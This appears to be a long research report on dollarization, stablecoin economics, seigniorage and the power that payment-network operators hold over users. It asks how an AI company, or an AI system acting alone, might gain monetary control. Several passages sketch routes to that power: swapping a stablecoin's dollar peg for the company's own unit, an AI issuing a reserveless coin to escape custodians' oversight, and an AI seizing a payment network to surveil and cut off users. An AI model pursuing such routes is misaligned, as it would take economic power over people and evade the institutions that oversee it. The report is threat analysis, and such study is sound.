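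People can take years to trust a currency again. The dollar's share of a country's deposits in one year predicts its share in the next with an estimated coefficient of about 0.83, after allowing for the country's usual level. By that estimate, a sudden rise in dollar deposits shrinks by about a sixth each year and by half in under four years, which is slow but far from irreversible. In Latin America, the median share fell from around 40 percent to roughly 20 percent over two decades, although the set of countries with data changed over time.

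Studies of single countries and regions also disagree about whether dollarization persists. *Dollarization Hysteresis and Network Externalities* uses daily loan records from an informal credit market in Bolivia. Its results are consistent with network effects causing the persistence, and they imply that a credible policy of stabilizing the exchange rate is not enough on its own to reverse dollarization. Temperley (2022), in *Currency Substitution and the Hysteresis Effect*, found a lasting effect in Argentina between 2003 and 2019. But Lebre de Freitas notes that dollarization fell substantially in some Eastern European economies after successful stabilization.

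Most of this evidence concerns savings, while Uribe's model concerns payments. Savers may keep dollars because they fear another crisis, even if nobody around them uses dollars. An AI company's money could stay dominant after the local currency recovered if network effects kept people using it, but if people held it out of fear, the company would lose savers as the central bank regained their trust.

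### Ecuador since 2000

Ecuador adopted the US dollar during a banking collapse. The sucre fell from about 7,000 to the dollar at the start of 1999 to about 25,000 a year later. By then, about half of bank deposits were already in dollars. On 9 January 2000 President Jamil Mahuad announced that the dollar would replace the sucre. A coup removed him 12 days later, but the next president, Gustavo Noboa, kept the plan, and the sucre stopped being legal tender that September. Inflation averaged 96 percent in 2000 and was below 3 percent by 2004.

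Ecuador kept the dollar under Rafael Correa, an economist who had criticized dollarization and was president from 2007 to 2017. Correa called it a mistake but said that leaving would do too much damage. A government that wants to leave has to convert people's dollar deposits into another currency, and savers who hear of the plan have a strong reason to withdraw their dollars first. The plan could therefore cause a bank run before it took effect.

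Correa's government did try a smaller measure in late 2014, when the central bank began offering its own mobile money, denominated in dollars. Critics suspected that the bank was preparing a new national currency. The accounts held only about $11 million when the system closed in 2018.

Ecuador is still fully dollarized. Its central bank cannot create the dollars the country needs, and the state gives up most of the income it would earn from issuing its own currency. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, approved another payment of about $600 million to Ecuador under a 48-month loan programme (IMF, 2025).

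No Ecuadorian government has fully tried to bring back a national currency, so the dollar's long survival there is weak evidence that such an attempt would fail. It is better evidence that fear of the transition can deter a popular president from replacing a currency, even over a decade.

### Zimbabwe since 2009

Zimbabwe's government did try, several times. Official annual inflation reached 231 million percent in July 2008, and people turned to US dollars and South African rand before the law allowed it. The government legalized foreign currencies for general use in January 2009 and suspended the Zimbabwe dollar that April. Prices stopped rising almost at once. The government later made four main attempts to restore a currency of its own:

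| Date | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Issued "bond notes", promising that each was worth one US dollar | Street traders valued them at less than a dollar |
| February 2019 | Turned bond notes and most bank balances into a new currency, initially 2.5 to the dollar | The new currency fell rapidly |
| June 2019 | Banned foreign currencies in most domestic trade | The government allowed them again in March 2020, and annual inflation reached 837 percent that July |
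| April 2024 | Launched the ZiG, backed by gold and foreign reserves, at about 13.6 to the dollar | The central bank devalued it by 43 percent in September 2024 |

When Zimbabwe introduced the ZiG, officials estimated that people made around 80 percent of transactions in US dollars. The government had already extended the legal use of foreign currencies to the end of 2030.

The government converted bank balances that people regarded as dollars into its own currency by decree, and savers lost most of the value of their savings. But it could not make people trust the new currency, and those who could get cash dollars preferred them. An AI company that held people's balances could try something similar by changing its terms, but it would probably find it just as hard to attract new savings afterwards.

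Zimbabwe is stronger evidence than Ecuador that a switch to the dollar is irreversible, because its government made serious attempts to displace the dollar and failed. One explanation, based on Uribe's model, is that inflation never stayed low for long enough. But the government had already destroyed one currency, and a more trusted central bank might have succeeded with the same measures.

### El Salvador's bitcoin law

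El Salvador had used the US dollar as its only official currency since 2001. On 7 September 2021, it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender as well. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no issuer that promises to redeem it, so its price against the dollar can change sharply. *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten, 2022) used the law to test why people rarely pay with such currencies. One possible reason is coordination, since people won't use bitcoin if they don't expect others to accept it. Another is the high cost of transactions.

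El Salvador's bitcoin law required every business to accept bitcoin, and the state accepted it for taxes. A government app called Chivo Wallet let people hold, send and convert bitcoin and dollars without fees. Everyone who downloaded it could receive $30 in bitcoin, almost four days' pay for a farm worker on the minimum wage. Drivers who paid with Chivo got a discount on petrol. But the government kept paying salaries and pensions in dollars, so it never gave people a regular income in bitcoin.

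In February 2022 Alvarez and colleagues surveyed 1,800 households across El Salvador face to face, because a telephone or internet survey would have missed the people least able to use the Chivo app. About 68 percent of respondents had heard of Chivo, and just over half of all adults had tried to download it, most of them for the $30 bonus. Only 20 percent of respondents kept using the app after spending the bonus, mainly for transactions in dollars, and fewer than 10 percent still used it for bitcoin. About 40 percent of all downloads were in the first month, and almost none were in 2022.

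Businesses weren't keen on bitcoin either. Despite the law, only 20 percent of firms accepted it, and 11.4 percent had made any sales in it. Bitcoin made up 4.9 percent of sales on average, and 88 percent of businesses that received it converted it to dollars. The blockchain, the public record of bitcoin payments, also shows that almost no bitcoin accumulated in the Chivo wallet over time.

The researchers found network effects, since people were more likely to adopt Chivo if others in their network had. But those effects were too weak to sustain its use, and they estimate that nobody would have used the app without the subsidies. Many people who knew of Chivo but had not downloaded it preferred cash or distrusted the app. Chivo required personal information, which cash does not, and the researchers consider privacy and transparency the main barriers to adoption.

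Paying people to join a network works only if they stay, but Salvadorans could take the $30 bonus and stop using bitcoin. They also already had the dollar, which worked well for them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that legal status and a bonus cannot displace a trusted currency, but much weaker evidence about a country where people want to abandon their own currency.

El Salvador's government later scaled back its bitcoin policy in exchange for an IMF loan. Under a preliminary agreement in December 2024 for about $1.4 billion, it would make accepting bitcoin voluntary, collect taxes only in dollars and gradually end its role in Chivo (IMF 2024). Legislators changed the law in January 2025 (The Tico Times, *IMF Agrees to Unlock $140 Million for El Salvador After Bitcoin Reforms*). The IMF's board approved the loan the next month, and by June 2025 El Salvador had access to about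 $231 million of it (IMF 2025).

*Bitcóin en El Salvador* (Ayala, 2026) describes President Nayib Bukele's retreat as reluctant. The government has kept accumulating bitcoin, but *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years* (Muth, 2026) reports that Salvadorans do not use it in daily life. In El Zonte, a village famous as "Bitcoin Beach", a visiting software developer paid for a restaurant meal with bitcoin and learned that it was the restaurant's first bitcoin payment that month. An outside lender could easily get the law reversed because so few people depended on bitcoin. A popular currency might have been much harder to remove.

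### Which governments digitize first

A government can also defend its currency by making it more convenient, as Brazil did with Pix. Cong and Mayer (2025), in *Strategic Digitization in Currency and Payment Competition*, model when governments choose to do this. Their model has a strong currency such as the dollar, a weaker but widely used one such as the euro or renminbi, and private digital money, which includes cryptocurrencies, stablecoins and payment services like Alipay that largely bypass the banks' systems.

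Each user divides a sum of money among the three according to how convenient they are for payments. The private money becomes more convenient over time, and faster when more people use it. Each government can put effort into digitization, which means upgrading its payment systems or launching a central bank digital currency (digital money issued by the central bank). More effort makes success more likely at any moment but does not guarantee it. Each government weighs wider use of its currency against the effort required.

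The country with the weaker currency digitizes its money first, because it has many users to gain and can keep more of them if it starts before its competitors. The country with the strong currency has little to gain at the start because most people already use its money. It makes a serious effort to digitize only when the private money or the weaker currency threatens its position. Countries with very weak currencies make little or no effort, because people will not want to hold a currency for payments if inflation makes it a poor way to save, however good the app is.

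While governments delay digitizing their currencies, those currencies stay inconvenient and more people adopt the private money, and this adoption makes it improve faster. A late upgrade then wins back fewer users, so governments have less reason to pay for one and may stop trying. Private money can end up dominating digital payments even though either government could have slowed it earlier. By contrast, regulation that makes private money less convenient encourages governments to digitize.

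The order in which countries act depends on the assumptions. *The Coming Battle of Digital Currencies* (Cong and Mayer, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the strong country good reason to move early and stop cryptocurrencies while they are small. In the later version, the strong country waits until it faces a challenge. The earlier version also suggests that countries with the weakest currencies, or none of their own, may benefit from adopting a cryptocurrency, citing El Salvador as an example. Salvadorans' lack of interest in using one counts against this, at least where the alternative is cash dollars.

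Brazil fits the prediction about weaker but widely used currencies, and the United States had no active plan for a central bank digital currency when Cong and Mayer wrote in 2025. But the private money in their model has no owner who plans ahead. An AI company could cut its fees just as a government was preparing an upgrade, or offer to link its network with the banks. Cong and Mayer find that governments begin to cooperate with private money only once it is widespread and they no longer expect to defeat it.

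### Digital dollars in weak-currency countries

Stablecoins make it easier to get dollars without a bank or physical cash. PaymentsJournal's *Are Stablecoins Weakening Emerging Market Currencies?* reports that their use has surged in high-inflation countries such as Lebanon, Nigeria, Turkey and Argentina. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (2026), from the BIS, describes a scenario of "digital dollarisation", in which people in developing countries rapidly replace their own currency with stablecoins. In its other scenarios, stablecoins remain mostly within crypto markets or become part of domestic payment systems.

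The amounts of stablecoins flowing into a typical country are not yet large enough to replace its currency. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that the median country's stablecoin inflows were close to zero in 2019, about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2021 and 0.9 percent in 2023. These are annual inflows, and the same coins may have left soon afterwards. In a 2026 speech, *Stablecoins*, the IMF's first deputy managing director, Dan Katz, said that stablecoins carried more than $30 trillion of transactions in 2025, but that by a BIS estimate only $390 billion of this was related to payments.

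Katz cites IMF research showing larger inflows in countries with high inflation, volatile exchange rates and weak institutions. Hofmann and colleagues found that past inflation did not predict inflows on its own. How much a fall in the currency raised local prices was a better predictor, and in developing countries a history of banking crises also mattered. Both findings could be right. A family in a country with high inflation has most reason to want dollars if its living costs follow the exchange rate, and most reason to avoid banks if they have failed before.

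Governments have found dollar deposits easier to limit than stablecoins. In countries where residents needed approval to open a foreign-currency account, the median share of deposits in foreign currency was about 5 percent, compared with over 30 percent elsewhere. Median stablecoin inflows were 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP whether or not a country restricted stablecoin use. Banks must obey local rules, but people can hold stablecoins in digital wallets that no company manages. However, researchers had to estimate each country's flows from web traffic to crypto exchanges, and they note that inflows might have been higher without the restrictions.

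In countries that already use dollars, Katz expects stablecoins mostly to replace dollars held in other forms. El Salvador uses the dollar, and its bank deposits have kept growing. The danger to the local currency is greater where people want dollars but cannot easily get them. Katz warns that smartphones could make dollarization much faster there than it was with cash and bank accounts.

Stablecoins can also expose an unrealistic official exchange rate. Tan (2026), in *Stablecoins and Fragility in Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes*, notes that traditional black markets reveal a currency's true price imperfectly because people trade privately, while stablecoin trading produces a price everybody can see. If that price fell suddenly, many savers might try to sell the currency at the same time.

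Issuing a stablecoin in the local currency may not slow dollarization. South Africans have shown even less interest in rand stablecoins than in dollar ones, according to Katz. A local stablecoin could instead speed it up, since people could exchange it for a dollar stablecoin on the same blockchain without going through a bank.

### Where an AI company's money could take over

An AI company would have its best chance of displacing the local currency in a country with high inflation, distrusted banks and limited access to dollars. It could offer a dollar stablecoin through an assistant that people already used. Katz expects AI agents to speed up the adoption of stablecoins in general. People would probably move their savings into the stablecoin first. If wages and rents followed, the central bank would lose much of its influence over the economy, and Zimbabwe's experience suggests that a later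 government would struggle to get it back.

If a company's dollar token displaced a country's currency, monetary control would pass to the United States rather than to the company. Monetary control means being able to change interest rates and the amount of money to steer prices and spending. An issuer that promises one dollar for each token has to follow the value of the dollar, which depends on the Federal Reserve. If American policy caused 8 percent inflation, the token would lose purchasing power as fast as the dollar, and the issuer could not prevent it. The United States sets policy for its own economy and has used other countries' dependence on dollars against them, as it did with Panama in 1988.

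AI could strengthen the dollar even if no AI company issued money. An article in Project Syndicate (2026) compares computing power with oil, which exporters have priced in dollars since the 1970s. If American companies sell most of the world's AI computing, buyers everywhere will need dollars, and AI agents may pay for computing in dollar stablecoins whose issuers hold US government debt. Cong and Mayer find that stablecoins backed by a strong currency increase that currency's use and reduce its government's need to create a digital version.

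A company might attract users with a stablecoin pegged to the dollar, then later replace the peg with a unit of its own. Zimbabwe's bond notes suggest this could fail. People whose debts and prices are in dollars would still need dollars, and they could move to a competing stablecoin that kept its peg. The plan would be more likely to work if contracts and prices were already in the company's own unit and users could not easily get dollars.

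A company that began with its own unit would have to compete with the dollar as well as the local currency. It could create some demand by selling its AI services only for its own money, much as governments create demand by collecting taxes in theirs. A business that spent 2 percent of its budget on AI would have little reason to hold this money, but one that spent half might want to save and set prices in it. The company would also have to choose what the unit was worth. If each unit bought a fixed amount of computing, savers would lose purchasing power whenever computing became cheaper.

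## What the issuer of a money earns

A company that issues money can earn from it in two ways, depending on what it promises the holders. If it promises to redeem each coin for a dollar, it has to hold the dollars it takes in, but it can keep the interest they earn. If it promises nothing, it can create coins and spend them, as governments have often done with banknotes. Economists call both kinds of income seigniorage.

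### Two ways to measure seigniorage

One measure of seigniorage is what the new money buys, Δ*M*/*P*, where Δ*M* is the amount of money the issuer adds to circulation in a year and *P* is the price level. A government that prints and spends 10 billion pesos when a loaf of bread costs 100 pesos gets goods worth 100 million loaves.

The other measure counts the interest the issuer earns on bonds it buys with its money, which pays holders no interest. If the bonds yield *i*, the issuer earns *iM*/*P* a year before costs. A central bank that issues a $100 banknote and buys a $100 bond at 4 percent earns $4 a year for as long as the note circulates.

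These are two ways of counting the same gain, so adding them would count it twice. At a 4 percent interest rate, $4 a year forever is worth $100 today, which is what the central bank would have got by spending the note at once. But an issuer that spends the $100 has nothing left to buy the note back with.

### The limit on printing

When a government prints money faster, prices rise faster and people hold less of it. In a 1956 study of hyperinflations, the economist Phillip Cagan described this with the formula *m* = *A* exp(−*απ*). Here *m* is the purchasing power of all the money people hold, *π* is the inflation they expect, *A* is what they would hold if they expected no inflation, and *α* measures how strongly expected inflation reduces their holdings.

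If inflation is steady and the economy isn't growing, the amount of money grows at the same rate as prices. Seigniorage is then that rate times people's holdings, or *πm* = *πA* exp(−*απ*). Its slope with respect to *π* is *A* exp(−*απ*)(1 − *απ*), which is positive when *π* is below 1/*α* and negative when it is above. Seigniorage therefore peaks at *π* = 1/*α*, where it equals *A*/(*αe*), with *e* about 2.718.

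Suppose that *α* is 2 and that people would hold money worth 10 percent of GDP if there were no inflation.

| Inflation (annual rate) | Money people hold (% of GDP) | Issuer's revenue (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The most this issuer can collect is about 1.8 percent of GDP, at 50 percent inflation. Doubling inflation to 100 percent would cost it about a quarter of its revenue. (The formula treats inflation as continuous, so a 50 percent rate leaves prices 65 percent higher after a year.)

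Governments have often pushed inflation above the rate that brings in the most revenue. Average inflation exceeded that rate in all seven hyperinflations that Cagan studied. For Germany in the early 1920s, the rate was about 20 percent a month, but prices rose by an average of 322 percent a month. One explanation is that people take time to expect higher inflation. Until they do, they hold more money than the formula predicts, and the government can collect more than it could at any constant inflation rate, but only by printing money faster and faster.

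### What governments collect

Most governments collect little seigniorage. Reid Click's *Seigniorage in a Cross-Section of Countries* (1998) put it at about 2.5 percent of GDP on average in 90 countries between 1971 and 1990, when inflation was high in much of the world. Rich countries with stable prices collect much less. People around the world hold US banknotes worth about 8 percent of American GDP. If the US government would otherwise have to borrow that money at 4 percent interest, the notes save it about 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Bolivia's government collected more than 10 percent of GDP by printing money in 1984, but it did so during a hyperinflation that soon wrecked the currency.

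A country that adopts the dollar, as Ecuador did, gives up the income from issuing its own money. If its people hold dollar cash worth 10 percent of GDP, the country loses about 0.4 percent of GDP a year at a 4 percent yield. An issuer can share this income, as South Africa does by compensating Lesotho and Namibia for the rand that circulate there. The United States has no such arrangement with dollarized countries, though Senator Connie Mack proposed one in 1999.

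If an AI company persuaded Ecuadorians to hold its dollar stablecoin instead of US banknotes, the company's income would come at the expense of the United States, not Ecuador. The US government might object, or it might welcome a company that invested its reserves in US government debt.

### What Tether and Circle earn

Stablecoin issuers take in a dollar for each coin, lend most of the dollars to the US government, and keep the interest. An issuer's yearly profit is roughly its reserves times their yield, minus its running costs and what it pays distributors and users.

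Tether, the largest issuer, had about $184 billion of its coin, USDT, in circulation on 30 September 2026. It held assets of about $191.5 billion, according to 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the company's quarterly statement. The assets included $132.4 billion in US Treasury bills (short-term government debt), $19.1 billion in gold, $14.2 billion in secured loans and $8.4 billion in bitcoin. Tether reported a "net operating profit" of $1.5 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of about 3.3 percent of the coins in circulation.

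Tether can keep nearly all the interest because people want to hold USDT even without being paid to. Fortune reports that these people include millions of savers in Argentina and Nigeria.

Net operating profit generally excludes changes in the value of bitcoin and gold, according to The Block's *Tether’s excess reserves fall by more than $4 billion* (2026). These changes can be larger than the interest earned. Tether reported profits of more than $10 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and *Tether minted around $15 billion in profit last year* (Estrada, 2026) gives a figure of around $15 billion for the whole year. In the first half of 2026, Tether had a net operating profit of about $3 billion but an overall loss of $3.2 billion. Bitcoin and gold both fell by more than 10 percent in the second quarter, though Tether did not explain the whole loss.

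Circle, which issues USDC, earns much less per coin. It had $73.9 billion of USDC in circulation at the end of September 2026, and its net income for the quarter was $226 million (品傳媒, *Circle第三季營收8.65億美元年增17% ARC代幣預售撐腰、裁員約5%*, 2026). But $182 million of the quarter's revenue came from selling a new token, ARC (Daodu, *Circle Reported 17% Revenue Growth*, 2026). Interest on the reserves fell 8 percent from a year earlier to $658 million, as their yield dropped to 3.54 percent.

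The previous quarter, from April to June, gives a clearer picture of the business. These amounts come from the results that Circle (2026) published, converted to a yearly rate for each $100 of USDC:

| Item | Per $100 of USDC |
|---|---|
| Interest on reserves | $3.49 |
| Other revenue | $0.18 |
| Distribution, transaction and other costs | −$2.16 |
| Operating expenses | −$1.33 |
| Remainder before other items and tax | $0.18 |

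Circle has to share most of the interest it earns with those who control access to users. It paid out 61 percent of its interest in distribution and transaction costs. Much of this goes to the crypto exchange Coinbase, whose customers hold large amounts of USDC. Circle's net income for the quarter was $48 million, or about 25 cents a year for each $100 of coins.

### Payments and balances

An issuer earns interest on the coins people hold, and earns no more interest when people spend them more often. USDC carried 79 percent of stablecoin transaction volume, according to PYMNTS's *Circle's $13.9 Trillion Stablecoin Paradox* (2026), but the amount in circulation was flat. In the third quarter of 2026, USDC transactions totalled $13.9 trillion, about 190 times the average amount in circulation. Transaction volume was up 49 percent from a year earlier, while interest income fell.

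An issuer could earn far less from AI agents if they hold its coins only briefly. Suppose agents spend $10 billion a day in a company's coin. If people keep the coins for a month before their agents spend them, they hold $300 billion on average, which earns the company $12 billion a year at 4 percent. If agents instead buy coins only when they need them, and each coin exists for one minute, average holdings are about $7 million and the company earns less than $300,000 a year. It would then need to charge fees, which would give agents a reason to pay some other way.

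A company could therefore dominate payments and earn almost nothing from issuing the money. To earn much interest, it would have to persuade people to save in its coin, or require them to keep a balance.

### Open USD and competition for the interest

The companies that distribute a stablecoin can also start their own. On 30 June 2026 a new company called Open Standard announced Open USD, a dollar stablecoin with more than 140 partners, including Visa, Mastercard, BlackRock, Coinbase and the payments company Stripe. Circle's shares fell by as much as 17 percent that day.

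Open Standard proposes to distribute the income from the reserves among the participants instead of leaving most of it to one issuer. Several institutions could create and redeem the same coin. PYMNTS's *Open USD’s Biggest Challenge Isn’t Circle or Tether, It’s History* (2026) presents this as an answer to the old problem of stablecoin distributors spending money to help another company become dominant. But the article describes the announcement as a letter of intent that left governance and members' obligations unresolved. Many of the partners also support competing stablecoins.

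Even so, Open USD gives distributors more bargaining power with other issuers. Suppose a distributor brings in $1 billion of coins whose reserves earn 3.5 percent, or $35 million a year. If Circle offers it 61 percent of the interest, the distributor gets about $21 million. If a consortium keeps a tenth for its costs and pays out the rest, the distributor gets $31.5 million. Circle could match that only by giving up most of its own share of the interest.

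Circle has little room to pay distributors more. If it had paid out 70 percent of its interest in the second quarter instead of 61, the extra $57 million would have exceeded its net income. Competition could therefore push the interest an issuer keeps down towards the cost of running the coin, with the rest going to distributors. Users might get some of it too, though American law forbids issuers to pay them interest directly.

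Judging by Tether's margins, this pressure seems weaker where users insist on a particular coin. The investor Matt Walsh told Fortune that people in Africa "ask for Tether by name". An AI company with a popular assistant might be in an even better position, because it would both issue and distribute its coin.

An issuer can share the income from a money without sharing control of it. Webster (2026), in *Open USD and the Questions 140 Logos Don't Answer*, points out that Stripe owns Bridge, which creates Open USD coins and runs their contracts. Open Standard's chief executive, Zach Abrams, also runs Bridge. Stripe helped to found the blockchain that the coin uses and plans to make Open USD the default stablecoin for the millions of businesses on its platform. An AI company that wanted power more than profit could do the same, giving its partners nearly all the interest in exchange for adoption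 while keeping control of the software.

### An AI company's coin

Suppose an AI company issues a dollar coin and earns 4 percent on the reserves. The table compares this income with US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year, and with the revenue of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion.

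| Coins in circulation | Interest per year | Left if distributors take 61% | Interest compared with Anthropic's revenue | Interest compared with federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | 6% | 0.06% |
| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $15.6 billion | 59% | 0.6% |
| $5 trillion | $200 billion | $78 billion | 294% | 2.9% |

A coin with $100 billion in circulation would be larger than USDC, but it would add little to the income of a leading AI company. At $1 trillion, the coin would be about three times the size of the whole stablecoin market in May 2026, and the interest could pay for a lot of computing if the company kept most of it. At $5 trillion, it would be worth roughly twice as much as all US banknotes. At a 4% rate, the interest would be $200 billion a year, which could make the company less dependent on investors and customers, though the federal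 government spends that much in about ten days.

The company could spend only the interest on its reserves and any assets beyond the $5 trillion it owed its coin holders. Lending so much to the government might give it some influence, and a threat to stop buying Treasury bills could frighten the markets. But the company would need another safe place for trillions of dollars, and the Federal Reserve could buy the bills instead.

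The 4 percent yield is also uncertain. Each one-percentage-point fall in interest rates would cost a $5 trillion issuer $50 billion a year, and the issuer's own demand for Treasury bills would tend to push their yield down.

### Redemption and runs

When a company creates more of its trusted coin to buy things, it also owes more dollars to coin holders, which limits how much it can safely buy this way. Suppose it has issued $100 billion of coins and holds $104 billion of reserves, a margin close to Tether's. If it creates another $10 billion of coins and spends them on data centres, it owes $110 billion but still has only $104 billion that it can pay out quickly. If everybody then asks for dollars, those who ask first get full value and the holders of the last $6 billion get nothing until the company can sell a data centre.

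Each holder therefore has a reason to redeem early if they expect others to do so, which means a rumour can start a run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion in reserves that Circle kept to back USDC. USDC briefly traded below 90 cents, even though more than nine-tenths of its reserves were elsewhere. It recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

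Holders can redeem their coins quickly even in normal times. They redeemed $87 billion of USDC in the second quarter of 2026, more than the average amount in circulation, while buyers bought $83 billion of new coins. Circle warns investors that a run could delay redemptions and leave the reserves too small to pay everyone. An issuer that had spent part of its reserves would have trouble paying redemptions as soon as people stopped buying new coins.

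Investing the reserves in riskier assets has a similar effect. Tether's assets exceeded its debts by $7.95 billion at the end of September 2026. A 29 percent fall in the value of its gold and bitcoin would have wiped out this margin, with everything else unchanged. The margin had halved between March and June of that year, from $8.2 billion to $4.1 billion.

TerraUSD, a stablecoin worth about $18 billion at its peak, was designed to work without ordinary reserves. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which the system created as needed. When holders rushed to exchange their TerraUSD in May 2022, the system created trillions of Luna, and Luna's price fell almost to zero. TerraUSD lost most of its value within about a week.

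A company that did not promise to redeem its money could not suffer a run on its reserves, but Cagan's limit would still apply. As the coins lost value, people would spend them sooner and hold fewer of them. If people could switch to dollars easily by phone, *α* might be 10 instead of 2. The company's revenue would then peak when inflation reached 10 percent, and it would be less than 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $370 million a year in an economy of $100 billion.

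### When users cannot leave

These limits weaken as users lose alternatives. If wages, rents and taxes were all paid in the company's coin and people could not easily buy dollars, *α* might be only 1. Revenue would then peak at about 3.7 percent of GDP, ten times as much as when people could leave easily. But compulsion does not remove the limit. The French state backed John Law's bank, and its notes still collapsed in 1720.

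An issuer would earn the most if its coin replaced the world's currencies. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so with the original values of *A* and *α* the issuer could collect about $2.2 trillion a year, nearly a third of US federal spending. But governments would first have to lose or give up control of their own money. The issuer would therefore need most of its power before it could earn this income, so it could not have used the income to gain that power.

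An AI company might also redeem its coins only for its own services. A customer who paid $100 for coins would receive computing that might cost the company $40 to provide, and some customers would never use their coins. Starbucks earns about $200 million a year from card balances that it expects customers never to spend. The AI company could spend the cash as it came in, as long as it could supply the services later. Its coins would lose their value if a competitor offered a much better AI, unless customers were already using them for other purchases.

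Government support would weaken the limits as well. If millions of households kept their wages in a coin, the government might rescue the issuer to protect them, and holders who expected a rescue would have less reason to run. The issuer could then take more risk with the reserves. But the government could set conditions on an emergency loan or take over the company, so its support would make the issuer more dependent on the state.

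An AI acting on its own would have particular trouble with reserves. The bank BNY is the main custodian of USDC's reserves, and a court could order it to freeze them. The AI could avoid custodians by issuing a coin with no reserves and keeping some of the coins for itself. Bitcoin's anonymous creator probably did something like this, and by a common estimate still has about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth some $92 billion at the price on 30 September 2026. But a large sale would push the price down, and many people have launched similar coins that nobody wanted.

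## How control of a payment network is used against its users

The operator of a payment network can have power over its users even if it earns little from the network. It can see who pays whom, refuse to carry a payment, and set the fees and terms for the rest. An AI company that ran a dominant network, or an AI system that took one over, would have all three powers. Governments, banks and card companies have used these powers many times, so their effects are better documented than most other parts of the argument.

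### The operator's three powers

Card records show the account, the shop, the amount and the time, though usually not what the customer bought. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out a person's records in 90 percent of cases. A bank or mobile money company already knows its customers' names, so it can see who gives money to a political party, a trade union or a particular lawyer.

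Refusing service can mean closing an account, blocking payments to one payee or cutting off a whole country. The harm depends on what other ways the user has to pay. A shopper carrying cash barely notices a declined card, but a company that cannot pay its foreign suppliers may have to stop work within weeks. The operator can also offer to restore service in return for something the user does.

Imposing fees and terms attracts less attention than cutting users off, because users who accept them can keep paying. Since October 2021 Mastercard has required banks that process payments for adult websites to make sure the sites check the age and identity of everyone shown. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, removed some sexual games after payment processors objected to them. Valve said the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Mastercard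 said it had not asked for restrictions on lawful games. The games' makers could not easily tell which company to complain to.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) presents the best-known theory of how states use such networks. Companies build centralized networks because they are cheaper and more useful than scattered ones, and most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it for purposes that the companies that built it never intended.

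Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its power over a hub. In the "panopticon effect", a state that can demand the hub's records learns about its adversaries' dealings, including those that take place entirely outside its territory. In the "chokepoint effect", the state cuts others off from the hub or punishes them for using it. The fewer hubs there are, the harder they are to avoid.

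A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over a network's hub to collect data from it or cut other countries off from it. It also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States could make American internet companies hand over data, for example, but had no comparable way to make them cut off other countries. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

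SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network for banks, became a single organization through which governments could watch or block much of the world's banking. In the 1970s, the New York bank now called Citibank built its own messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. Its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about relying on a rival's system, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

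In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data, which were especially hard for SWIFT to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury's access to the data stayed secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in 2006. Some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but Farrell and Newman find that the dominant politicians in the EU quietly approved as long as the United States shared what it learned.

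In this theory, the private operator is mainly an instrument of the state. An AI company with its offices and data centres in the United States would be a hub under American authority, so a dominant network might give more power to the US government than to the company. The company could keep the power for itself only if the government supported it or could not control it. Its competitors might also refuse to depend on it, as Citibank's competitors refused to depend on Citibank.

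### Iran's exclusion from SWIFT

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. A US Senate committee then backed a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT. In March the EU banned SWIFT, a Belgian company bound by EU law, from serving the Iranian banks on a sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank.

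Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Nobody knows how much of this was due to SWIFT cutting off Iranian banks, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran adapted by bartering, buying gold through Turkey, and leaving oil money in accounts in China and India to spend on goods there.

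Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made reconnection to SWIFT a priority in the nuclear talks, and it was a key part of the 2015 agreement. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it threatened SWIFT again. This time the EU opposed the exclusion, but SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had reasoned that Washington might struggle to act alone against a united EU, given where SWIFT is based. The episode suggests that a network's exposure to American punishment can matter more than where it is based.

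European governments tried to get around the American measures through a company called INSTEX, which opened in 2019 and closed in 2023 after completing only one transaction. Iran had more success on its own, earning about $40 billion from oil exports in 2021.

### Russia and the Mir cards

In 2014, American sanctions over Crimea led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks. The Russian government responded by setting up NSPK, a payment processor owned by the central bank, and requiring card payments within Russia to go through it. NSPK launched its own card, Mir, in December 2015. The state then made banks use Mir cards for public salaries and pensions, which gave Mir millions of users who had not chosen it.

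After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it lost access to several parts of the international payment system:

| Date in 2022 | What Russia lost | Who decided | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Use of about $300 billion of central bank reserves abroad | The United States, the EU and their allies | Gold in Russia and reserves in Chinese yuan |
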